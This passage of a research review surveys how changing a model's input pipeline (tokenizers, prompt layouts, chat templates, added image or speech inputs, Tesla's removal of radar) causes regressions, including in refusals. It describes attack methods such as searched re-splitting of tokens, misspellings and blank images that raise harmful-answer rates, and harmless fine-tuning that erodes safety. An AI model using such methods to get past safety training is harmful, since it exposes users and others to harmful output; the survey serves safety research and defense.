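With plain retraining, Llama's score for following instructions fell by 11 points, while its general knowledge score fell by less than two. Matched retraining prevented almost all of the 11-point loss. Both versions used the same new tokenizer, so most of that loss came from the retraining method. But matched retraining didn't help Gemma follow instructions, and Llama still lost about seven points on Chinese exam questions. The experiments didn't include a model retrained on the same data with its old tokenizer, so the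 data may have caused part of the remaining losses.

Switching from word pieces to single bytes is more disruptive. Llama's score for following instructions fell to 49.2 even with matched retraining, and its general knowledge score fell to 55.9. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) found a similar weakness in another method. The method recovered general knowledge well when Llama 3.2 moved to Qwen 2's tokenizer, but it did not sufficiently preserve instruction following in the move to bytes.

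Reading single bytes should in principle make spelling easier, since the model receives each letter separately. The seven tests in the table cover neither spelling nor code, so they don't measure whether those abilities survive a transfer. Some losses in coding ability can be predicted from the tokenizer alone. For example, Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer of T5, an older language model, cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages require.

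### Changes in the layout of a prompt

A prompt's layout can change while the tokenizer stays the same. Altıntaş and colleagues asked their models what cubic meters measure, writing the unit in several ways. All fourteen models correctly answered "volume" when the unit was written as `m^3`. Eight did so for the LaTeX form `$m^3$`, and only two when the exponent was in braces, as in `$m^{3}$`. This was a single question, but broader layout changes also had large effects. Putting spaces between the letters of English text reduced accuracy by an average of 64% in relative terms, and hyphens reduced it by 67%. Shortening a question into keywords, as in a web search, reduced it by 38%, while writing everything in lowercase reduced it by only 7%.

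These layout results belong under (b), because the researchers did not retrain the models on the new layouts. They also tested publicly available models that had been trained for much longer, probably on more varied text. The average drop in these models was 9% for LaTeX, 12% for scientific notation and 46% for styled characters, compared with 22%, 28% and 53% in the researchers' own models. Training on varied layouts may therefore remove much of the effect for some formats and little for others. The public models also differed in size, data and design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing those formats.

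Developers can also convert unusual layouts to a standard one before the text reaches the model. XGLM's tokenizer does this, which explains why its model lost only 11% with styled characters. But the conversion also removes distinctions that other tasks need. It turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2, so "m²" and "m2" become the same input. It also reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, and in some programming languages that spacing determines what the code does.

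For chat models, the layout also includes the chat template's markers. These are often tokens themselves, so a developer who replaces the tokenizer has to choose between keeping the old markers and adopting the new tokenizer's. This choice can affect refusals as well as accuracy. To test whether retraining removes the effect of a new template, a developer could retrain two copies of a model on the same conversations, one in the old layout and one in the new. Scoring each copy on the same questions in its own layout would separate the effect of the layout from that of retraining. Scoring both copies in the old layout as well would show what happens to users whose software still sends the old markers.

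## Experiments on refusals and other safety behavior

A change in a prompt's tokens or layout can also affect whether a language model refuses a harmful request. Refusals may be easier to lose than abilities such as arithmetic, because developers usually train models to refuse late in training and with far fewer examples. Most experiments measure the harmful answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. A model that refused every request would have a perfect rate of zero, so the more informative experiments also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

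### The same text in different tokens

A text can be split into tokens in many ways, but a tokenizer normally uses the same split every time, and the model trains only on that split. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) tested models on the same text split in other ways, using only tokens from the existing vocabulary. The weights stayed the same, so this is evidence of kind (b).

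They began with the version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, that has no chat training. They split one token at a time in 20 sentences and measured the change in −ln(*p*), in nats, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to a given continuation. Over 526 splits the median change was +0.11 nats, which lowers the probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely. Typical splits therefore do little harm, but a few do a lot. The worst added 4.02 nats, which divides the probability by about 56.

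They then tested refusals in the chat version of the model with 200 harmful requests. It gave no harmful answers when the requests were split into tokens in the usual way. With random, unusual splits, 23% of attempts produced a harmful answer, and with splits the researchers had searched for to do the most damage, 40% did. These rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers had overcounted harmful ones in an earlier round. A person checked 56 answers it had labeled unsafe in that round and found only 39 of them harmful.

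Chat service users cannot choose where their text is cut into tokens, but a new tokenizer changes the cuts in many requests at once. The result for random cuts is therefore more relevant to a tokenizer change than the result for cuts found by search. A real change would also introduce tokens the model has never seen, and developers would normally retrain the model before releasing it.

To find out what had gone wrong inside the model, Wolf and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained one probe to separate harmful from harmless requests and another to identify which of six topics a harmful request was about. They trained both on requests in the usual tokens and did not change them afterwards. The table shows how often each probe was right on 63 new harmful requests.

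| Tokens | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% | 76% |
| Random cuts | 60% | 57% |
| Cuts found by the search | 32% | 59% |

The search weakened the refusal signal far more than random cuts did, but the topic was about as readable after either. The search targeted refusals, so this doesn't prove that refusal signals are naturally more fragile. A search aimed at the topic probe instead weakened the topic signal and left the refusal signal mostly intact, although that test came before an error in the attack code was corrected. Random cuts, a fairer comparison, lowered the refusal probe's score by 40 points and the topic probe's by 19, but the two scales differ, since always guessing the most common topic would already score 35%.

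When the researchers added the missing signal back into the model's activations, it refused 79% of the requests it had answered harmfully under the search. A random signal of the same strength had no such effect. The refusal mechanism therefore still worked, but the unusual tokens had failed to trigger it. Adding the signal is not a practical repair, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests.

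### Consistency training and its cost

Wolf and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to behave the same way however a prompt is cut. A frozen copy of the old version reads the prompt in the usual tokens and writes an answer. The new version reads the same prompt in the usual tokens and in eight random cuts. In the main variant, training compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each next token of the answer, and minimizes

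loss = (*d*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)/3,

where *d*<sub>0</sub> is the difference when both versions read the usual tokens, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the two largest of the eight other differences. Like positive-congruent training, this rewards the new version for matching the old one, but here the two versions can read different inputs. It needs no labels, because the old version's behavior is the target.

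On OLMo-2-7B, consistency training lowered the harmful answer rate under the search from 40% to 2%, while refusals of safe requests stayed at about 7%. The training data had to include harmful requests, since with harmless ones alone the rate fell only to 31.5%. The training also protected against random misspellings, although the training data contained none. Misspellings raised the original model's harmful answer rate from zero to 19.5%, but after consistency training the rate was 1% or less.

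The cost in ability depended on the model. Each cell gives the original score followed by the change in points.

| Model | General knowledge | Arithmetic word problems | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.7%, −3.9 | 82.3%, −3.3 | 68.2%, −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 57.5%, −2.4 | 75.9%, −7.5 | 69.3%, −21.6 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 53.2%, −10.4 | 74.5%, −9.2 | 73.0%, −22.7 |

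A variant that matches the versions' internal activations while they process an answer harmed the two smaller models less, though each still lost more than 13 points in following instructions. The main variant also made OLMo-2-7B and Gemma more vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which adds text to the request. On OLMo-2-7B, that attack's success rate rose from 66% to 82%. As in Angioni and colleagues' image experiments, protecting one safety behavior weakened another that the training did not cover.

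### Harmless retraining and the chat template

Retraining can weaken refusals even when the input pipeline and the training data both seem safe. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless instructions and answers made chat models noticeably less safe. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated how much this effect depends on the prompt's layout. They trained Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on grade-school math problems, three times per layout, then tested the retrained models on 400 harmful requests from four categories in which such models tend to do badly.

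The plain layout below contains only the user's message and the model's usual markers around it. The other layout adds a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful and safe.

| Layout in training | Layout in use | Math problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not retrained | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
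| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Models retrained without the safety prompt but used with it kept most of the gain in math and nearly all of their refusals. Lyu and colleagues suspected that a model that becomes more compliant in training will show this mostly in the layout it trained on. After an input change, developers have good reason to retrain on exactly the layout that users will send, which in these tests gave the best math scores but more harmful answers. However, using a different layout from the one in training does not by itself keep a model safe. In a third layout without a safety prompt, the model trained on the plain layout gave 20.5% harmful answers, compared with 4.8% before retraining.

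The choice of test requests mattered just as much. On a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the harmful answer rate in the plain layout rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. A developer who checked only that set would have concluded that the model still refused harmful requests.

These results don't show that refusals are more fragile than abilities. The math score rose because the researchers trained the model on math, and they did not measure abilities they hadn't trained.

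Adding examples of refused requests to the training data is an easy repair, and Lyu and colleagues found that it reduced harmful answers to almost zero on requests in a style similar to the examples. They also wrote 100 harmful requests that resembled the math problems. The original model refused almost all of these, but the retrained model often complied, even when its training data included the refusal examples. Changing the layout between training and use still helped with these requests.

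### Protecting the tokens that carry refusals

A more targeted repair constrains only a few tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model. For each token, they averaged how much more probability the safety-trained version gave it than the base model did, across every position in the safety-trained version's answers to harmful requests. The tokens with the largest differences included "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide".

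The researchers then changed the probabilities of the top 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. Raising these probabilities cut the harmful answer rate on a set of test requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the rate was 35.0% when they raised the probabilities of 50 random tokens instead. Blocking the top 50 tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%, so the model's safe answers did not depend entirely on those tokens.

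Their training method, PACT, adds a penalty at each position of an answer:

penalty = Σ *q*(*v*) ln[*q*(*v*)/*p*<sub>new</sub>(*v*)], with *q*(*v*) = *w*(*v*)*p*<sub>old</sub>(*v*)/Σ *w*(*u*)*p*<sub>old</sub>(*u*).

Both sums run over the safety tokens. The weight *w* is the average difference in probability found earlier, and *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> are the two versions' probabilities. The penalty grows as the new version departs from the old one on the tokens that matter most for refusals, and leaves other tokens largely free to change. Harmful training examples can also lower the old version's confidence in the safety tokens, because the old version has to continue from the start of a harmful answer. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the old version makes without seeing the request.

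The researchers tested PACT on four model families and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful examples in the training data. They report that task accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and that harmful answer rates were 6% to 9% on one test set and 14% to 30% on another. The rates on the second test set are still high for a deployed assistant.

PACT would be harder to use after a tokenizer change because its list of safety tokens is specific to one vocabulary, so developers would have to rebuild it. If the new tokenizer splits "cannot" into "can" and "not", the first token of a refusal could also be the first token of a helpful answer.

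### Adding images to a language model

The closest experiments to a case under (a) give a text-only model a new type of input and test it before and after. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, did this with the same Llama 2 chat model that Lyu and colleagues used. They attached an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers. They first trained only a small network connecting the encoder to the language model, then trained that network and the language model together. Automatic filters had already removed every training example with text or images flagged as unsafe.

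On harmful text-only requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after retraining. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%, and no single score changed by more than three points. This is the most direct evidence that retraining for a new input can damage refusals while leaving other abilities intact. The refusal and ability tests are not equally hard, though. Most of the rise in harmful answers came from a set that includes disguised requests, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On a set of more direct requests, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

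The experiment also lacked a model retrained on a similar amount of text without images. Lyu and colleagues found that training on harmless text alone can weaken refusals, so some of the loss might have occurred without the new input. A smaller comparison by Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, has the same limitation. They labeled 1,800 answers by hand and found that three published image models gave more harmful answers than the text models they were built from.

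### Lost judgment or a higher threshold

Lee and colleagues' model also refused fewer harmless requests. Its refusal rate on questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. The model's general tendency to refuse may therefore have weakened, rather than its ability to recognize harm.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, separate these two possibilities with a method from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

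separation = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and threshold = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A high separation means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request well, and a high threshold means that it refuses little.

These formulas apply roughly to Lee and colleagues' results if every answer that was not harmful is counted as a refusal. *H* then falls from 89.6% to 45.6%. The separation falls only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75, while the threshold rises from −0.86 to 0.48. By this estimate, most of the damage was a general drop in refusals, which should be easier to repair than a lost ability to recognize harm. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different test sets, and an answer that isn't harmful is not always a refusal.

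Zhang and colleagues measured how attaching an image affects refusals in models that already accept images, which is evidence of kind (b). They tested 17 open models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 22 combinations in all. Each combination received 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests, once as text alone and once with a blank image attached. The refusal threshold clearly moved in 17 combinations, with more refusals in ten and fewer in seven. One small Qwen model went from refusing 40% of harmless requests to 74%, while a version of LLaVA, an older image model, went from refusing 62% of harmful requests to 29%. Ordinary photographs had similar effects.

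The separation did not clearly change in 11 of the 22 combinations. The blank image did not clearly shift the threshold for two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, with or without reasoning. An added image therefore does not always weaken refusals, but a developer who tests only with text cannot know how an image will affect a given model's refusals.

When the image carries part of the request, the average effect is more consistently harmful. *MMAligner* (2026) compared text-only requests with versions that included images but kept the same meaning. Across four open models, the refusal rate for unsafe requests was on average 31.6 percentage points lower with images.

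### Speech

The evidence on speech is more mixed. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024) found that a Qwen chat model gave harmful answers to fewer than 8% of harmful requests, while the two audio models built on Qwen did so significantly more often. The newer audio model was safer than the older one.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of more recent speech models with the same requests in written and spoken form, in English and Chinese. The models refused explicitly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. However, they often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech, and many gave their usual answer when only the voice or background sound revealed the danger. For example, a child might ask how to replace a ceiling light. The strongest models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked, and they responded appropriately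 when the prompt stated it in words, but they did not act on the voice alone. A test suite of translated or spoken versions of old harmful requests would miss this failure, because it occurs with requests whose wording is harmless.

Retraining can make a model answer harmful spoken requests that it used to refuse. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three existing audio models on harmless spoken questions. This is a case of (c), because the models already accepted audio. Training on a random three quarters of one dataset raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 32.7% in Kimi-Audio, from 7.7% to 24.6% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.2% to 11.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The most damaging selection of harmless examples raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 87.1%.

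Roh and colleagues also ran a control that most of these experiments lack. They trained two of the models on the same questions, once as speech and once as written transcripts, kept everything else the same, and always tested them with spoken requests. In one comparison, the form of the training input had opposite effects on the two models. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 20.2% of requests after training on speech, but to only 2.1% after training on text, which is below its original rate. Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.4% after speech and 16.4% after text.

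### Repairs after adding a new input

Lee and colleagues compared several repairs on their image model. The last column is the average score on three tests of understanding images.

| Version | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Harmless requests refused | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding images | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| Images added | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
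| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |
| Blend of two versions | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6 |

Mixing in safety examples had almost no downside and largely solved the problem for images, but it did little for text, perhaps because the examples came from a dataset built for image models. When Lee and colleagues gave another model safety training with only text examples, its rate of harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% for text, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% for images. Developers who add an input type may therefore need safety examples for both the old and the new one.

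Separate safety training afterwards nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused harmless requests even more often than the original had. Its image score fell mainly because its score on one test of two-choice questions dropped from 61.2 to 2.0. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

The last version in the table blends two models, one with the extra safety training and one with further training on image conversations. This blend gave the best balance, but the researchers chose its proportions using the same kinds of tests they report, so the result may look better than it would on new requests. The two models shared a recent ancestor, which also mattered in Schumann and colleagues' blending experiments.

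Safety examples are harder to collect for images than for text, so some researchers try to reuse what the model learned from text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that an internal refusal signal extracted from text also works for requests with images. Strengthening that signal made several models safer without retraining.

More recent safety training for images may also have fewer side effects. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that can either answer questions about a picture or mark the object a user describes. The model refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when they were posed as questions, but only 9.7% when they asked it to mark an object. Further training raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. Refusals of harmless requests similar to the training data stayed at or below 5.3%, and the model's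 score on each skill stayed within 3.5 points of the original. The paper cites an earlier result in which safety training with an older dataset raised another model's refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

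## Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone

Evidence from public roads is much messier than evidence from the experiments described so far, in which researchers chose the cases and controlled what changed. Tesla's removal of radar is the best-documented public case of a company taking a sensor out of a driving system already in use. Most of what outsiders know about its effects comes from the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which include crash reports, letters to Tesla and complaints from owners.

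### What changed in 2021

Radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and fog, dust and glare interfere with it far less than with a camera. During a 2016 investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that its cars used both radar and camera signals to decide when to warn of a forward collision or brake in an emergency. Tesla had designed both functions to detect vehicles ahead that were slow, slowing down or stopped.

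In mid-2021, Tesla began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla also developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. NHTSA does not say whether Tesla restricted any features during the change.

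The input pipeline therefore changed, but NHTSA's public documents do not show that Tesla retrained its models. Tesla very probably did, since the agency later asked about training data for the software that detects poor visibility. But Tesla could in principle have kept its camera networks and removed only the software that combined their output with the radar's. The case belongs under (a) only if Tesla retrained the models.

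### The argument for removing radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that radar made the cars less safe. *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, an article by the editor of the electric vehicle news site Electrek, quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" now that cameras have become so good. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which reading to use. For example, if the radar picks up an echo from an overhead sign while the camera shows an empty road, and the software uses the radar reading, the car brakes unnecessarily.

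Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk did not respond to that point. Electrek also mentions reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

Musk could be right, because removing a noisy signal may improve real software even though it can't improve the best possible policy. Testing his claim would require running both systems on the same scenes. As a rough prediction, if radar caused many false alarms, unexpected braking should be less frequent in cars without it.

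### Complaints about unexpected braking

On February 16, 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22002), an early stage of a defect investigation, covering about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's opening report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), describes complaints that the cars braked suddenly at highway speed while using driver assistance, often several times in one drive. Owners called this phantom braking. The report does not mention radar.

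| Date | Owner complaints received by NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| February 16, 2022 | 314 |
| May 4, 2022 | 758 |
| June 29, 2026 | 1,182 |

The May figure comes from a letter that NHTSA (2022) sent to Tesla, and the others come from the agency's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The opening report gave the February figure as 354. Some of the complaints listed in the opening report are missing from NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), so the agency probably removed them after review.

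Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Those figures imply a deceleration between about 1.5 meters per second squared, which is mild braking, and about 9, which is nearly the hardest braking possible on a dry road. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking, and many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA identified no collisions.

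The agency's only comment on the role of radar was that Tesla's complaint and field data showed some behavior that "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. It did not specify which behavior, or how closely that behavior followed the change. Complaints to NHTSA began rising in November 2021, several months after Tesla started removing radar. The delay may be because few cars lacked radar at first, but a later software release could also have caused the rise.

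Publicity could also explain the increase in complaints. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with recall 21V-846, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. The total number of complaints more than doubled in the eleven weeks after the investigation opened. Complaints to NHTSA made up less than 5% of the 25,900 known incidents, counted without duplicates, and 25,731 of those incidents were in Tesla's own records. If news coverage had persuaded twice as many affected owners to write to the agency, complaints would have doubled without any change in the cars.

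Owners of older cars also reported more phantom braking, especially after the May 2021 software update, according to a 2022 Electrek article. If those cars had stopped using their radar, their owners could compare how the same car behaved before and after the change. But owners who have read about phantom braking are more likely to notice and report it.

A comparison within the 2021 model year would be more informative. Tesla began the switch in the middle of 2021, so that model year probably includes cars with and without radar. If the earlier cars still used their radar, the two groups would have differed in radar use but been similar in most other respects, and their owners would have seen the same news. In its May 2022 letter, NHTSA asked for each car's manufacturing date, hardware and software version, and this data would make the comparison possible. The closing report contains no such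 comparison.

In a version of a later letter dated May 14, 2024, NHTSA (2024) also considered asking for a chart of every software release from May 2021 to the end of 2023, with the number of cars affected. Such a chart could help separate the effect of losing radar from the effects of later releases. The July letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), does not include this request, although NHTSA still asked which software each car was running at the time of an incident. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of the company's final response secret.

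### Why the complaints declined

Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case on June 29, 2026 without a recall, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

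If the cars really improved, they did not need radar to avoid most of this braking. Better software could apparently tell shadows from obstacles using the cameras alone, so the original problem may have come from how Tesla had trained or tuned the system. In that case, the cameras still captured the information the system needed, and Tesla could fix the regression without restoring radar.

But Tesla may also have made the cars less likely to brake when the cameras were uncertain. As in the earlier example of dark patches on the road, that would reduce needless braking but cause the cars to miss more real hazards. Phantom braking complaints would fall either way. Some owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had learned to expect. To tell these explanations apart, engineers would have to measure missed hazards as well as false alarms, on the same scenes, before and after each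 update.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other investigation concerns hazards that Full Self-Driving (FSD) missed. FSD is Tesla's driver assistance software, which can steer and brake but requires a driver to supervise it. The agency opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility, and later identified nine. One person died and another was injured.

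In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's older cars used both radar and cameras to detect vehicles ahead, so it is plausible that radar would have helped, but NHTSA does not estimate how many of the crashes it would have prevented.

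The degradation detection system was supposed to handle these conditions. Tesla began developing an update to it on June 28, 2024, the day after the company reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It apparently would have made no difference in the other six.

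In April 2025, Tesla also said publicly that a new method called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated its cameras' problems with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when the update had gone out or which cars had it. If Tesla changed how the software receives the cameras' signal, this was another change to the input pipeline and would need its own tests.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying and analyzing crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to underreporting. The report on the fatal crash came seven months after it happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because many reports came several months or more after the crashes. According to a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's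 automated reporting system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, so the most serious crashes may be the easiest to miss.

The labeling problem also affects testing, because engineers have to find foggy scenes among the recordings before they can score them separately. If Tesla could not consistently identify crashes in fog or glare, it may also have had trouble collecting a complete set of such scenes for its tests. However, the limits Tesla described concern crashes, and it may have labeled its training and test scenes better.

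On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, which also mentions six more crashes under review. NHTSA's opening report for this stage raised the estimated number of cars from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million.

### NHTSA asks about regressions

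On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency had noticed that Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a measure of performance. It asked how Tesla defines and calculates them, and whether the definition has changed. It also asked for any validation in poor visibility before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions or sensor configurations.

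The definition of a regression matters because improvements in some scenes can offset negative flips, which are scenes that the old version handled and the new one fails. If Tesla counts a regression only when an average score falls, it could report none even when there are many negative flips.

Several other requests correspond to possible causes of a lost behavior.

| Information requested | What it could help establish |
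|---|---|
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether the software had enough rare cases to learn from, and the tests enough to detect a loss |
| Detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the cameras still provide the necessary information |
| Correct and incorrect detections, and the thresholds used | Whether the model or the threshold is at fault |
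| Changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and their side effects | Whether fewer false alarms meant more missed hazards |

NHTSA's requests for training examples and thresholds concern two parts of the degradation software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds for each part because of direct photon-counting, which may have made the old thresholds unsuitable. It also asked for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the software. Ten examples could reveal obvious labeling errors but are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

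NHTSA also asked for the time between a visibility problem coming into view and the system recognizing it, and for the time until the driver receives an alert. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 29 meters each second, so a system that recognizes every fog bank may still do so too late. A test that records only whether the system eventually detected the fog would miss a regression in timing.

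Prompt detection is of little use if the driver does not notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. This change belongs under (c) because it altered a component downstream of the model. It could make the whole system worse without changing any measure of the model's performance.

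The press paid particular attention to NHTSA's request about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had given the agency during the earlier stage of the investigation. The agency wrote that the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for related messages, test records and the original sources of any data. Electrek's editor expects the document to show that radar catches situations that cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The title would also fit a description of a few incidents, or a proposal that later tests contradicted, so the test records would be much better evidence.

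The letter also lists 15 public claims by Tesla and Musk, and NHTSA asked whether each matches what the system can do. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" in response to a video of a car using it in poor visibility. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". If these claims were accurate, losing radar would matter little in fog or snow. But one successful drive is weak evidence about rare failures, because a system that fails on one foggy drive in a thousand would still complete the other 999.

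### Tesla's response

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. A week before the deadline, the company asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about regressions and "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to September 23. The counts of fog, glare and dust examples were still due in August. Tesla wrote that it needed time to locate and compile its validation work from before and after the 2021 change. This suggests some records exist, though they may not include a direct comparison.

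As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and there is no sign of a recall or that the investigation has closed. Some answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response in the same investigation, so no public version was available.

### The missing comparison

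The public evidence shows that Tesla changed the input, that complaints about phantom braking later rose, and that cars using only cameras crashed in conditions that impair cameras. It does not show how the radar system would have handled the same situations, and a crash in fog is a regression only if the old version would have avoided it. A lower crash rate since 2021 would not rule out a regression, because Tesla improved many other parts of the software in that time.

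In its July 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla about 148 recorded clips of false slowdowns from one of the company's own investigations. These clips show why the old and new systems are hard to compare. Engineers could run the current version on the recorded camera images to see whether it still brakes. But if the cars recorded no radar, engineers would have to invent the missing readings to run the old system. Every clip is also a failure of the system that recorded it, so they could find only cases where the old system did better. A fair test would also need scenes that the camera-only system handled correctly.

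Tesla may be able to solve this problem with older cars. The FSD investigation includes cars from as early as the 2016 model year, and Tesla fitted radar to its cars before the change. If those radars still work, the cars could record radar and camera data on the same drives. Tesla could then run the last software version that used radar and the current version on the same recordings, and count the cases that each handles correctly.

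That would show which behaviors the update lost, but it wouldn't separate the effect of removing radar from the effects of five years of other changes. To do that, Tesla would have to train two copies of its current system in the same way, one with radar and one without, and score both on the same foggy, dusty and sunlit scenes. The current radar might perform poorly in such a test, as Musk's argument implies, while a higher-resolution one might help. NHTSA asked for comparisons across configurations, but only "if they exist".

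## Vehicle recalls that followed a software release

Outsiders cannot tell which of Tesla's releases changed which behavior after the company removed radar. Recall filings are often more specific. When a US manufacturer recalls vehicles over a safety defect, it must send NHTSA a Part 573 report. The report lists the affected versions, describes the defect, its cause and the repair, and includes a chronology of how the company learned of the problem. For a software defect, a thorough report gives the dates of the release that introduced it, the first known failure and the repair.

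The form has no field for the last version that worked correctly, or for whether the company retrained a model. Companies also leave some fields empty or fill them in later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, originally described the repair only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Two weeks later, Waymo amended the report to explain what the new software did and when the cars received it.

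A company can recall a system for something it never did properly, so not every recall involves a regression. The range of affected versions can help distinguish the two cases. If the recall covers only versions from a particular release onward, that release probably broke something, but if it covers every version up to the repair, the ability may have been missing from the start.

### Waymo's taxis and stopped school buses

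Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driverless vehicles. Some of them stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

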